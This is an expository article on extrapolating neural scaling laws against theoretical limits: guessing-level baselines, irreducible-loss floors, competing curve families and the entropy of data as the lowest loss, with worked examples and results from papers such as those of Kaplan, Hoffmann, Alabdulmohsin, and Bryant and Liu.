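# Testing scaling-law extrapolations of AI performance against theoretical bounds

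## What a scaling law predicts and which limits it must respect

A neural scaling law is a formula that relates a machine-learning system's performance to the resources used to make it. Researchers derive one by training a series of small systems, measuring the performance of each, and fitting a curve to the measurements. Developers extend the curve to decide how large a system to build next, and forecasters extend it to estimate what later systems will be able to do.

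The usual curve is a power law, which continues indefinitely in both directions, but performance has limits at both ends. A system that has learned nothing still gets some answers right by guessing, and even a perfect system cannot predict the result of a coin toss. If an extrapolated curve passes such a limit, the forecast is wrong there, however well the curve fits the existing data.

Several groups independently discovered power-law learning curves. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) traces them to work by Cortes and colleagues in 1993. The term "scaling law" caught on after *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) fitted such curves to the kind of model now used in chatbots.

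### What the axes measure

The horizontal axis of a scaling plot shows the number of parameters (N), the amount of training data (D), or the training compute (C). Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. Researchers count text data in tokens, the units into which software splits text before a model reads it, usually words or pieces of words. Compute is the total arithmetic in the training run, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications of decimal numbers.

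For language models, training compute is C ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Making a prediction takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter for each token, and the backward pass, which computes how to correct the parameters, takes about twice as many operations. Training Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens therefore took about 6 × 10^23 FLOP.

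The vertical axis shows performance. On an exam-style test this is accuracy or its complement, the error rate. For language models it is more often the cross-entropy loss. At each position in a text the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the loss is the average of the negative logarithm of the probability p that it gave to the token that actually came next:

L = −(1/n) · Σ ln p_i

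Loss is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural and in bits when it is base 2; one nat is about 1.44 bits. A model that gives the true token a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69 nats, or exactly 1 bit, on that token. The loss is zero if the model is certain of the true token, and 6.9 nats if it gives that token a probability of one in a thousand. An average loss of 2 nats per token is equivalent to giving the true token a probability of 13.5% every time. Loss per token depends on how the tokenizer splits the text, so researchers who compare models with different vocabularies use loss per byte instead.

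Few users care about a model's loss in nats, but the loss changes smoothly with scale. OpenAI chose loss for its GPT-4 forecast, described below, because it tends to be less noisy than other measures.

### Why a power law is a straight line

A pure power law has the form y = b·x^(−c). Taking logarithms of both sides gives

log y = log b − c · log x

which is the equation of a straight line with slope −c. On log-log axes, where each step along an axis multiplies the quantity by a fixed factor, the curve is therefore straight, and extending it takes no more than a ruler. Equal ratios on one axis produce equal ratios on the other.

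Kaplan and colleagues found that loss falls as a power law, with exponents of 0.076 for parameters, 0.095 for data and 0.050 for compute. Doubling the parameters therefore lowers the loss by only about 5%, and ten times the compute lowers it by 11%. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (Zhao and Ren, 2026) shows that halving the loss requires 2^(1/c) times as much of a resource, where c is its exponent. For compute, that is about a million times as much.

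Followed far enough to the right, a line like this reaches any loss above zero, however small. Kaplan and colleagues saw no bend in their data at the upper end, but wrote that performance "must flatten out eventually before reaching zero loss", because natural language is partly unpredictable. The common remedy is to add a constant:

L(C) = E + A·C^(−α)

Here E is the irreducible loss, which would remain even with unlimited resources. The rest is the reducible loss, which scaling can remove. On log-log axes, only the reducible loss follows a straight line, while the total loss bends and levels off at E. Most developers still use the version that Hoffmann and colleagues gave in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β. The second term is the loss due to the model's limited size, N, and the third is the loss due to its limited training data, D. Each term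 shrinks as N or D grows.

The constant affects the fitted slope as well as the endpoint. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) found in *On the origin of neural scaling laws* that leaving it out can understate the exponent by more than a factor of two. A forecaster who fits a straight line to the total loss therefore makes two errors that partly offset each other. The line understates how fast the reducible loss falls, and it omits the floor that the total loss approaches.

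OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a forecast of this form. Shortly after the training run began, and without looking at partial results, OpenAI fitted a power law plus a constant to the losses of models trained on up to 10,000 times less compute. The curve matched GPT-4's final loss on an internal codebase that was not in the training data. The report shows the match in a graph but gives no figure for the error.

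Other extrapolations have been less accurate. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* offered its formula mainly as a way to divide a compute budget between model size and data. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) used the formula to predict the loss of larger runs from smaller ones, and the predictions were poor and got worse as the gap in compute widened. Some loss of precision is unavoidable. A small error in the exponent causes a prediction error that grows with the logarithmic distance from the data, and Zhao and Ren point out that estimating the floor as well adds uncertainty that is entangled with the uncertainty in the slope.

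### The three regions of a learning curve

The modern version of the idea that a power law holds only between two limits comes from *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness, Narang and colleagues, 2017). The Baidu team took training sets for translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition, and divided each into subsets of increasing size, each roughly double the last. They searched for the best-fitting model for each subset and scored every model on the same held-out examples. In all four domains, error fell as a power of the amount of data, with exponents mostly between 0.07 and 0.35, smaller than the 0.5 or 1 that theory had led them to expect.

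They sketched the shape as three regions. In the first, where training sets are very small, a model does no better than guessing. The second is the power-law region, the straight part. The third is a region of irreducible error, where more data no longer helps because the outcome is partly random or some examples are mislabeled.

Hestness and colleagues had stronger evidence for the guessing region than for the irreducible region. They observed the guessing region directly on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. With fewer than about 25 pictures per category, their models had a cross-entropy of about 6.9 nats (ln 1,000) and an error near 99.9%, which is what picking a category at random gives. They had reached the irreducible region only in toy problems.

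They did see real curves go flat, but because the smaller models had run out of capacity. A speech model with 1.7 million parameters stopped improving at around 170 hours of audio and one with 6 million at around 860 hours, while a model with 87 million stayed close to the trend for longer. A plateau can therefore show the limit of one model without showing the limit of the task.

Rosenfeld (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Deep Learning*, turned the sketch into a single formula. He first combined the model size m and the data size n into x = a·n^(−α) + b·m^(−β) + c∞, a power law with a constant. Then he bent the upper end towards the guessing level ε₀. Written without the complex numbers of the original, the result is

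error = ε₀ · x / √(x² + η²)

When x is much larger than η, the fraction is close to 1 and the error stays at ε₀. When x is small, the error is roughly proportional to x and follows the power law down to its floor. Rosenfeld said he chose this form for the transition for convenience.

It still extrapolated well. He used models with at most one-sixteenth of the parameters and one-eighth of the data to predict the larger ImageNet results, with an average deviation of 4.5%. The method failed when the small models performed near chance, where error barely changes with scale and so gives almost no information about how steeply it will fall later.

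### A worked example

Suppose a laboratory tests its models on an exam with four options per question. A model trained with 10^20 FLOP gets 40% of the questions wrong, and every hundredfold increase in compute halves the error. The pure power law is then

error = 40% × (C / 10^20)^(−0.15)

Extending the line back to 10^18 FLOP gives an error rate of 80%. Random guessing gives 75%, so a model on the line would have to do worse than chance. The line crosses the guessing level at about 1.5 × 10^18 FLOP, and the formula can't be used to predict error below that point.

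Extrapolated, the line gives an error of 20% at 10^22 FLOP, 10% at 10^24 and 5% at 10^26. Suppose that 6% of the official answers are wrong. A model that answers every question correctly will then have a measured error of 6%, and it could do better only by reproducing the examiners' mistakes. The line falls below 6% at about 3 × 10^25 FLOP, so the forecast of 5% is out of reach.

The trouble starts well before the crossing. Say the laboratory has only two measurements, 40% at 10^20 and 20% at 10^22, and must decide what floor to assume. With a floor of 6%, the reducible error has dropped from 34 points to 14, and if it keeps shrinking by that ratio the next values are 5.8 and 2.4 points above the floor. The same calculation for other floors gives these results:

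| Assumed floor | Exponent | Error at 10^20 FLOP (measured) | Error at 10^22 FLOP (measured) | Forecast for 10^24 FLOP | Forecast for 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.15 | 40% | 20% | 10% | 5% |
| 6% | 0.19 | 40% | 20% | 11.8% | 8.4% |
| 15% | 0.35 | 40% | 20% | 16% | 15.2% |

All three curves pass through both measurements, so the measurements can't be used to choose between them. If the true floor is 6%, the forecaster who ignored it is too optimistic by 3.4 points at 10^26 FLOP. The forecaster who set it at 15% is too pessimistic by twice as much, and would conclude at 10^24 FLOP that progress on the exam was nearly over. Assuming a limit where none exists also makes a forecast too pessimistic.

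Ignoring the guessing level distorts a forecast in a different way. Suppose the laboratory also has a tiny model, trained with 10^16 FLOP, that gets 75% of answers wrong because it is guessing. A straight line from that point through the 40% error at 10^20 FLOP is too flat. It gives 29% at 10^22 FLOP, where the real figure is 20%, so the forecast for the larger model is too pessimistic.

### How anyone knows where a limit lies

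Some limits follow from logic alone. Random guessing on a test with k equally likely options produces an error of (k − 1)/k, accuracy cannot exceed 100%, and cross-entropy cannot fall below zero. These limits are certain but often too loose to be useful. For example, a forecast of 0.01 nats per token for ordinary English satisfies the zero bound but is absurdly low.

Researchers who build the data source themselves can derive a tight limit on loss before training any model. Barkeshli and colleagues trained models on random walks over an artificial network of 8,192 points with about 13 links each. Even with full knowledge of the network, each next step is a random choice among about 13 links, so the irreducible loss is about ln 13, or 2.6 nats, per step.

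Real text and real exams have no known design from which to derive the limit, so it has to be measured. Experts can recheck an exam's answer key, and people can guess the next letter of a text to show how predictable it is. Hestness and colleagues suggested the human error rate as a rough guide, reasoning that any error people avoid, given the same information, cannot be irreducible.

A good model's loss likewise bounds the floor only from above. On a sample of recent text, *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) reports a loss of 0.334 nats per byte for DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base, the lowest of any model it tested. The floor for that text cannot plausibly be higher than this, but the measurement doesn't show how much lower it is.

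To fill that gap, the same study fitted a floor to its scaling curves and got 0.317. If this is right, further scaling can remove only about 5% of the best model's loss. If the true floor were 0.25, scaling could remove five times as much. The fitted value is the weakest kind of limit because it depends on the assumed shape of the curve and on data that all lie above the floor.

Sometimes the data barely constrain the irreducible loss. *Predict before you train* (2026) fitted the formula with a constant to models that classify jets, the sprays of particles from high-energy collisions. The estimate of this loss ranged from 0 to about 0.2, depending on the fitting method. The true value must be above zero because the 210 classes of jet overlap, but the best fit set the estimate to the smallest value the search allowed. The paper reports only an upper limit, not an estimate.

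Conversely, a fitted curve can have a floor even when the loss could in principle reach zero. Sparse autoencoders are networks that re-encode the internal activity of a language model in a more readable form and then reconstruct it. Because a large enough one could reconstruct its input perfectly, *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) expected no irreducible loss, but its curves fitted substantially worse without one. The paper suggests that part of the activity may have little structure and be very slow to learn. On pure random noise, the loss fell with an exponent of only 0.04, against roughly 0.26 on real activity from a small language model. With an exponent of 0.04, the loss falls by 9% for each tenfold increase in size, which is hard to tell from a constant over the range of an ordinary experiment.

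## The loss of a model that has learned nothing, and curves that level off there

The upper limit on loss is easier to find than the floor, because it depends only on how many answers are possible. *Practical Scaling Laws* (Bryant and Liu, 2026) derives it from a predictor with no information, which gives each of K possible outcomes a probability of 1/K. The predictor's loss is −ln(1/K), or ln K, whichever outcome occurs, so its average loss is also ln K, whatever the data. This uninformed baseline is 2.30 nats for ten handwritten digits, 4.61 nats for 100 kinds of picture, and 10.82 nats for the 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary of OpenAI's GPT-2.

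### A tighter baseline from token frequencies

A uniform guess is a poor one for text, where a few tokens are very common and most are rare. A predictor can ignore the context completely and still do better if it has counted how often each token occurs. Suppose that token i makes up a fraction f_i of the text and that the predictor always gives it the probability q_i. The average loss is then

−Σ f_i ln q_i = −Σ f_i ln f_i + Σ f_i ln(f_i / q_i)

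The last sum is never negative, and it is zero only if every q_i equals f_i. The best predictor of this kind therefore assigns each token a probability equal to its frequency, and its loss is −Σ f_i ln f_i, the unigram entropy. In a toy language of four tokens with frequencies 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, this entropy is 1.21 nats, compared with ln 4 = 1.39 nats for a uniform guess.

The gap is wider for a large vocabulary. As a rough illustration, if token frequencies follow Zipf's law (the r-th most common token has a frequency proportional to 1/r), the unigram entropy of 50,257 tokens is about 7.6 nats, more than 3 nats below the uniform guess. Unigram entropy also depends less on arbitrary choices. Adding 10,000 tokens that never occur in the text makes the text no harder to predict and leaves the unigram entropy unchanged, but it raises ln V from 10.82 to 11.01.

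Neither figure is the maximum possible loss. A uniform guess gives every token a probability of 1/V, but a trained model can give the true token less. If it gives the true token one chance in a million, its loss on that token is 13.8 nats, and the loss grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. A model that has memorised a small training set can give very low probabilities to the true tokens in new examples, and so have a higher loss than a model that has learned nothing.

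Bryant and Liu avoid this problem by using the lowest validation loss (the loss on examples kept out of training) reached during a run, which a developer gets by stopping at the right moment. An untrained network usually starts near a uniform guess, so this minimum can hardly be far above ln V.

### Where the GPT-3 curve crosses the limit

In 2020 OpenAI published this fit with its language model GPT-3:

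L = (C / 3.47×10^8)^(−0.048)

Here C is training compute in petaflop-days, each of which is 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP. GPT-3 has the same vocabulary as GPT-2, so its uninformed baseline is 10.82 nats. The fit is a pure power law and must exceed this value somewhere. Solving for C gives

C = 3.47×10^8 × 10.82^(−1/0.048) ≈ 10^−13 petaflop-days

or about 8 million FLOP. By the rule C ≈ 6ND, that is enough to train a model of 1.4 million parameters on a single token. With the illustrative 7.6 nats as the limit, the crossing moves up to about 10^10 FLOP, which is still fewer than 2,000 tokens for the same model.

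Developers don't need forecasts for runs like these. Even at 10^18 FLOP, a very small experiment, the curve gives 3.2 nats, well below ln V. The GPT-3 fit will pass a check against ln V at any scale where a developer would use it, so passing is no evidence that the fit is right.

The limit matters more when data are scarce. The formula of Hoffmann and colleagues, usually called the Chinchilla form, has a data term B/D^β that grows without bound as the training set shrinks. With their published constants, the formula predicts a loss above the uninformed baseline for any training set smaller than roughly a million tokens, however large the model. Developers who fine-tune a model or train on expensive measurements may have less data than that, and they often repeat it many times in training. The other common case is classification. With ten classes the baseline is only 2.30 nats, and a network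 trained on a few dozen images has a loss close to that.

### Four families of curve

*Revisiting Neural Scaling Laws in Language and Vision* (Alabdulmohsin, Neyshabur and Zhai, 2022) sorted the curves then in use into three families and added a fourth. In the formulas below, x is the resource, ε is the loss or error rate, ε₀ is its value for random guessing, ε∞ is the floor, and the exponent c is negative.

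| Family | Formula | Value as x → 0 | Value as x → ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | ε = βx^c | infinite | 0 |
| M2 | ε = ε∞ + βx^c | infinite | ε∞ |
| M3 | ε = β(1/x + γ)^(−c) | infinite | βγ^(−c) |
| M4 | (ε − ε∞) / (ε₀ − ε)^α = βx^c | ε₀ (if α > 0) | ε∞ |

M1 is the pure power law, M2 adds a constant, and M3 came from work on machine translation. In M3, the term 1/x dominates for small x, and the curve follows the same power law as M1. For large x the constant γ dominates and the curve flattens. Expanding the formula shows that the remaining distance to the floor then shrinks in proportion to 1/x, whatever the exponent c. M3 therefore approaches its floor much faster than M2 does with the small exponents typical of deep learning. None of the three has an upper limit.

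M4 has one by construction. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues wanted an S-shaped curve, so they started from a weighted average of the guessing level and the floor:

ε = [g / (1 + g)] · ε₀ + [1 / (1 + g)] · ε∞

The quantity g must be very large when x is small and must shrink to zero as x grows. Setting g = βx^c meets both conditions and makes the curve a power law at large x. Rearranging then gives

(ε − ε∞) / (ε₀ − ε) = βx^c

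The numerator is the remaining distance to the floor, and the denominator is the distance already covered from the guessing level. The last step was to raise the denominator to a fitted power α. When α = 0, the denominator equals 1 and M4 reduces to M2. M4 can therefore reproduce an ordinary power law with a floor when the data follow one, and can deviate from it when they do not.

For a task with two possible answers, where guessing gives 50% errors and the best achievable error rate is 20%, the formula with α = 1 gives an error rate of 47% when g is 9, 35% when g is 1, and 23% when g is 1/9. The matching power law with a floor, 20% + 30% × g, gives nearly the same error rate when g is 1/9 (23.3%), but it gives 290% when g is 9.

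### A test where the best possible error is known

To compare the families fairly, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues needed a problem whose floor they knew in advance. They drew random points on the surface of a sphere in 100 dimensions and cut the sphere in half with a hidden plane. They labeled each point by its half, then flipped each label with a probability of 20%. Even someone who knew the plane exactly would get 20% of the labels wrong, so the floor is an error rate of 20%.

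The researchers trained logistic regression, a simple classifier, on samples of increasing size. With very few points it did little better than guessing. It then improved quickly, and only later did its error in excess of 20% follow a power law. They fitted all four families of curves several times, each time leaving out the samples below some cutoff size, and subtracted the known 20% from each fitted curve. A correct curve should then be a straight line on log-log axes.

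M4 passed at every cutoff, while M2 passed only at the highest, when every remaining point lay in the power-law region. This is useful in practice because someone with real data does not know where that region begins. But the problem was an easy one for M4, with a single noise level, a guessing level known exactly, and a learning curve with the S shape that M4 was designed to have.

The tests on real models were back-tests, in which the researchers generally fitted each family to the first half of a learning curve and predicted the second half, so the longest extrapolation was to twice the data. They measured the root-mean-square error of the logarithm of the loss, where 0.01 means an error of about 1%.

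M4 gave the best predictions in more than 70% of 72 image-classification tasks. In machine translation, it was best or about equal to the best for four of five models. For one standard translation model, its error was 1.0%, compared with 3.9% for M2, 8.9% for M3 and 26% for M1.

The results were different for language models with 17 million to 1.1 billion parameters. The pure power law M1 had an error between 1.5% and 2.3%. Adding a floor (M2) cut the error to less than 0.2%, and M4 was at most slightly better than M2. This is what we would expect from the GPT-3 calculation, because these learning curves were already far below the guessing level. On ten noisy tests from BIG-Bench, a collection of language tasks, M3 did as well as M4.

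Alabdulmohsin and colleagues also tried M4 with the exponent α fixed at 1. Prediction error on one ImageNet measure rose by a factor of 1.6 to 4.4, depending on the model. Besides having both limits in the right place, the curve needed α to control how gradually or sharply it left the upper limit.

### Five conditions for a curve in two variables

The four families treat one resource at a time. Rosenfeld and three co-authors had already asked what a curve in two variables, model size and data size, ought to look like. In *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales* (2019) they set five conditions:

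1. If either the model or the dataset shrinks to nothing, the error is that of a random guess.
2. With the dataset fixed, the error falls as a power of model size and then levels off at a value set by the dataset.
3. With the model fixed, the error falls as a power of dataset size and then levels off at a value set by the model.
4. There is an irreducible error that belongs to the dataset itself.
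5. The curve is smooth, and it never rises when the model or the dataset grows.

A sum of two power laws and a constant meets all of these except the first, so Rosenfeld's formula, described in the previous section, bends the sum towards the guessing level at the top.

The first condition has a problem. According to a footnote in the paper, a model of no size and a model with no data need not have the same guessing level, except in special cases such as a dataset with equally large classes. Text is not one of these cases, because a large network that has seen no data can do no better than a uniform guess, with a loss of ln V. A network too small to use any context, but trained on plenty of text, could still learn the token frequencies and reach the unigram entropy. For images, the paper uses the error rate of a random guess, (K − 1)/K. For language, it estimates the upper limit from the data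 as a sixth free parameter instead of using ln V.

The fifth condition does not quite match their own measurements either. They note that error starts to rise with model size past some point, which differs between datasets.

### A curve that allows for repeated data

Bryant and Liu drop the fifth condition. Their formula has three inputs: the number of parameters N, the number of different training examples D, and the total number of examples seen during training T, counting repeats. T/D is the number of passes over the data, called epochs. The formula is

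L = E + (L₀ − E) · h / (1 + h)

h = a/N^α + b/T^β + c·N^γ/D^δ

L₀ is the uninformed baseline, which is calculated beforehand. The other eight constants are fitted to the data. The fraction h/(1 + h) is 0 when h is 0 and approaches 1 as h grows, so the loss always lies between E and L₀. If a single power law replaces the sum, the formula becomes M4 with α fixed at 1.

Each term of h represents one reason a model may fall short. The first, a/N^α, reflects having too few parameters, and it remains even with unlimited data and training. The second, b/T^β, reflects stopping training too early, and it falls with every example seen, whether new or repeated. The third, c·N^γ/D^δ, reflects overfitting, in which a model memorises its examples and learns too little of the general pattern. This term grows with the size of the model and shrinks with the number of different examples, and further training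 does not change it.

With D fixed and unlimited training, the first and third terms pull in opposite directions, so the loss is lowest at one particular model size:

N* = (α·a·D^δ / (γ·c))^(1/(α+γ))

Beyond that size a bigger model is worse. In the measurements on 60,000 handwritten digits, the best size was around 250,000 parameters.

The authors chose the formula by listing how the loss should behave at the extremes and comparing this with the Chinchilla form:

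| Limit | Expected loss | Reason | Chinchilla form |
|---|---|---|---|
| N → 0 | L₀ | the model cannot represent anything | infinite |
| D → 0 | L₀ | there are no examples | infinite |
| T → 0 | L₀ | there has been no training | infinite |
| N → ∞, with D and T finite | L₀ | unlimited capacity, finite training | E + B/D^β |
| N and T → ∞, with D finite | L₀ | complete overfitting | cannot express it, since T = D |
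| N, D and T → ∞ together | E | nothing is in short supply | E |

The Chinchilla form is correct only for the last row. In the new formula, that row holds only if the data grow fast enough relative to the model for N^γ/D^δ to approach zero.

The first three rows are close to matters of logic, apart from the choice between ln V and the unigram entropy. The fourth and fifth are disputable claims about how networks generalise. Bryant and Liu themselves mention double descent, in which test error peaks when the number of parameters is close to the number of examples and then falls again as the model grows. Their fits give the two rows little support. For a physics task involving flow through porous material, the exponent γ was 0.000, so the third term does not depend on model size and the fitted curve does not rise to L₀ for an infinitely large model. For a small language task γ was 0.032, so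 a model ten times larger increases the term by only 8%.

For large language models trained for a single epoch, T equals D. If h is also small and overfitting is negligible, the formula reduces to the Chinchilla form, with A = (L₀ − E)·a and B = (L₀ − E)·b. At an h of 0.05, which the paper takes as typical of Chinchilla's scale, the two differ by about 0.02 nats.

The formula also gives a quick test of whether a target is possible. Solving it for h gives

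h = (L − E) / (L₀ − L)

A target below E would require a negative h, which no choice of model size, data or training can produce, so a planner can reject such a target before doing any further calculation. The test is only as good as the estimate of E, which the paper describes as the hardest of its constants to estimate because it takes runs in which N, D and T are all large.

### Predictions on held-out runs

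Bryant and Liu tested the formula on nine sets of training runs. They made four themselves: simple networks on handwritten digits (MNIST), image networks on pictures in 100 classes (CIFAR-100), networks on the porous-flow task (Darcy), and small language models on children's stories (TinyStories). They deliberately included extreme settings, training the digit networks on as few as 10 images and some of the language models on the same text thousands of times. The four sets together used about 6 × 10^18 FLOP, which is tiny by the standards of language models.

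The other five sets came from published studies of language models, including the Chinchilla runs. For the 50,000-token vocabularies, L₀ was about 10.8 nats. One set recorded loss in bits per character. Its limit of 4.0 bits is an estimate, because converting the exact per-token limit required assuming an average of four characters per token.

For each set, they held out the roughly 10% of runs with the most compute and predicted them from the rest. They then did the same with the runs that had the most unique data, for 18 comparisons in total. The competing formulas were the Chinchilla form, a variant by Muennighoff and colleagues in which each repetition of the data counts for less, M4, a broken power law (several power laws joined smoothly), and a nine-parameter formula called Farseer.

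The new formula had the lowest median error in 16 of the 18 cases. In those 16, the next-best formula's error was typically 1.5 times as large. On the Chinchilla runs with the most compute, the new formula's error was 0.8%, compared with 2.3% for the Chinchilla form and 1.5% for Farseer.

The formula was less accurate than a competing one in two cases. On the TinyStories runs with the most compute, its error was 0.183, compared with 0.079 for Muennighoff's variant, and the Chinchilla form and Farseer also had lower errors. On the MNIST runs with the most data, its error was 0.137, compared with 0.124 for the Chinchilla form. Both sets of runs use little data and many epochs, the conditions the formula was designed for.

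The score of 16 out of 18 is less firm than it looks. One of the five published studies, by Gadre and colleagues, contributed only 35 runs, and each test held out four of them. Its results are identical in both tests, presumably because the same four runs were the largest by both measures. Bryant and Liu warn against reading anything into a narrow lead on this study's data. They also report that all 16 wins are statistically significant, but they tested this by refitting both curves to 200 random resamples of the same training runs and counting how often their formula won. In the closest case it won 62% of the time, which is significantly different from 50% with 200 resamples, but the resamples add no new experiments.

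The comparison also puts M4 at a disadvantage. Bryant and Liu used a version without the exponent α, and removing α had made M4's errors up to 4.4 times larger in the earlier study. They also gave M4 only one input, although the runs varied in several ways at once.

### How much of the gain comes from the bound

The authors refitted their formula with parts removed. One version lacks the bound, so h can push the loss above L₀, and another lacks the overfitting term. The table gives the median errors for some of the runs, including both cases in which the full formula did worse.

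| Runs | Held out | Full formula | Without the bound | Without the overfitting term | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | most compute | 0.127 | 0.173 | 0.867 | 0.295 |
| MNIST | most data | 0.137 | 0.097 | 1.272 | 0.124 |
| TinyStories | most compute | 0.183 | 0.123 | 0.235 | 0.079 |
| Chinchilla | most compute | 0.008 | 0.009 | 0.021 | 0.015 |
| Chinchilla | most data | 0.008 | 0.007 | 0.026 | 0.013 |
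| Porian | most compute | 0.063 | 0.098 | 0.063 | 0.083 |
| Porian | most data | 0.033 | 0.115 | 0.033 | 0.081 |

On MNIST, the overfitting term matters far more than the bound. It is the only part of the formula that depends on the number of different examples. Without it, the curve gives the same loss for a network trained on 10 different images as for one trained on 60,000, if both have processed the same total number of images, counting repeats.

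The Chinchilla runs give a similar result, but the improvement there comes from a more flexible curve. Removing the bound changes almost nothing, whereas removing the overfitting term brings the error back to about that of the Chinchilla form. Each model saw its data only once, so the term can hardly be measuring the effect of repetition. According to the paper, it acts as a second power law in the amount of data, and it makes up 64% of h in the middle of the range.

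The opposite is true of the runs by Porian and colleagues. Removing the overfitting term makes no difference, while removing the bound raises the error to about that of the Chinchilla form. These were smaller language models, some with only 330,000 parameters, and their losses were much nearer the upper limit, L₀. In the middle of the range, the fitted curve gives about 4.3 nats, which is 42% of the way from its floor to L₀, compared with 13% for the Chinchilla runs. The predictions were good even though the fitted floor, E, was 0, an implausible value that would make text perfectly predictable.

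Across the 18 comparisons, the bound lowered the median error in 11, raised it in 6 and left it unchanged in 1. Those 6 include both comparisons that the full formula lost. Without the bound, the formula would have beaten every rival on the MNIST runs with the most data, but it would still have lost on TinyStories. However, the version without the bound beats every rival in only 8 of the 18 comparisons and ties in 2. About half of the full formula's wins therefore depend on the bound, and the rest come from the extra terms.

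Even where the bound helps, the height of the limit only partly explains why. The fraction h/(1 + h) bends the curve long before the loss gets near L₀. At h = 0.3 it is already 23% lower than h. Bryant and Liu also tried 1 − e^(−h), which has the same two limits but bends less at first. By the published medians, this version beats the rivals almost as often, in 15 comparisons with one tie. But its error was 0.057 instead of 0.033 on Porian's runs with the most data, and 0.104 instead of 0.137 on the MNIST runs with the most data, low enough to win a comparison that h/(1 + h) had lost. The uninformed baseline determines the curve's limit but not its shape on the way there. M4 could fit that bend to the data with its exponent α, but none of the versions Bryant and Liu tested includes such an exponent.

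## The entropy of text as the lowest possible loss

A developer can calculate the upper limit on loss before training a model. The lower limit is defined just as exactly, as the entropy of the data, but nobody knows its value for real text. Calculating it would require knowing the true probability of every possible next word in every context.

### Why no predictor can beat the entropy

Suppose that in some context the next token is i with true probability p_i, and that a model gives it the probability q_i. The model's expected loss is then

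−Σ p_i ln q_i = −Σ p_i ln p_i + Σ p_i ln(p_i / q_i)

The first sum on the right is the entropy of the next token. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. The unigram entropy came from the same equation, with a predictor that ignored the context. Averaging over all contexts gives

loss = entropy of the data + KL divergence between data and model

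The divergence cannot be negative. For any positive number z, ln z ≤ z − 1, and so

Σ p_i ln(q_i / p_i) ≤ Σ p_i (q_i / p_i − 1) = Σ q_i − Σ p_i = 0

The left-hand side is the divergence with its sign reversed. It is zero only if every q_i equals p_i. The entropy is therefore the lowest expected loss that any predictor can have, and only a perfect predictor reaches it.

A coin that lands heads 70% of the time has an entropy of 0.61 nats per toss, and no predictor can have an expected loss below that. A predictor that gives each side 50% has an expected loss of 0.69, and one that gives heads 90% has an expected loss of 0.76. On a short run, though, the loss can fall below the entropy by luck. If a run of ten tosses contains nine heads, the 90% predictor has a loss of only 0.33 per toss. Such luck averages out over a long text. But a model that has memorised a text can reproduce it with a loss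 near zero, however long it is, so any comparison with the entropy needs text that the model has not seen.

Jeon and Van Roy (2024), in *Information-Theoretic Foundations for Neural Scaling Laws*, illustrate the limit with an omniscient predictor, whose loss equals the entropy even though it knows the process that generates the data. They show that an ordinary model's loss exceeds the entropy by at most the sum of an estimation error and a misspecification error, which correspond to the D and N terms of the Chinchilla form.

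A developer cannot find the entropy of text by measuring a model's uncertainty, even if the model is calibrated. A model is calibrated if the tokens to which it gives a probability of 70% turn out to be correct 70% of the time. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* shows that a fully calibrated model's loss equals the average entropy of its own predictions, however much it has failed to learn. A predictor that knows only the token frequencies is perfectly calibrated, but its uncertainty equals the unigram entropy, which is too high an estimate of the entropy of text. Developers usually extrapolate a scaling curve instead.

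### When a fitted constant measures the entropy

In *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020), Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues trained transformers on images, video, captioned pictures and mathematics problems. They fitted a power law plus a constant to the loss on each kind of data. They interpreted the constant as the entropy of the data and the power-law term as the KL divergence between the data's true distribution and the model's.

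This interpretation depends on the stated assumption that a transformer can model the data exactly, given unlimited data and then unlimited size and compute. If it cannot, some divergence remains at infinite scale, and the constant is the entropy plus that divergence.

Context length can make the assumption fail. A model that reads only the last K tokens cannot achieve a loss below the entropy of the next token given those K tokens. On average, more context can lower this entropy but never raise it, so a constant fitted to short-context models can be too high for a model that reads more. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, applies the same idea to tasks, where the floor is the entropy of the output given the input. A developer can sometimes lower this floor by adding a relevant document to the input.

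The mathematics problems show how the training recipe can produce a constant that is not an entropy. Each question determines its answer, so the entropy of the answer is zero. Yet on a test set with problems harder than any in training, the fitted constant was 0.28 nats per token for the model-size curve and 0.14 for the compute curve. Henighan and colleagues expected some loss to remain on these harder problems even if the training loss fell to zero. They add that weight decay, a training setting that keeps parameters small, may have affected the compute curve.

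The disagreement between 0.28 and 0.14 is a warning about the fits, because a dataset has only one entropy. The image fits agree more closely. For 8×8-pixel images, the curve in compute gave a floor of 602 nats per image and the curve in dataset size gave 599. For 16×16-pixel images, the floors were 2,023 and 2,013. This agreement is some evidence that the fits are sound, but it cannot rule out an error due to the architecture. All the models were transformers, so any structure that transformers cannot learn would raise both floors.

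### Images that a model can almost exhaust

Henighan and colleagues took the images from a set of about 100 million web photographs and shrank them to three sizes. Each pixel has three colour values between 0 and 255, and the model predicts these one at a time, so an 8×8 image takes 192 predictions. A uniform guess has a loss of ln 256 = 5.55 nats per value, or 1,065 nats per 8×8 image. The floor of 602 nats is a little over half of that.

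According to the fitted curve, a model with a billion parameters is about 4 nats per picture above this floor. Henighan and colleagues conclude that such models are nearly perfect for 8×8 images. The exact distance is uncertain because the two estimates of the floor differ by 3 nats, but the model is within about 1% of either estimate.

Larger pictures are very different:

| Image size | Fitted entropy per image | Reducible loss at 1 petaflop-day | Compute for a reducible loss of 1 nat |
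|---|---|---|---|
| 8×8 | 602 nats | 4 nats | 1.9 × 10^3 petaflop-days |
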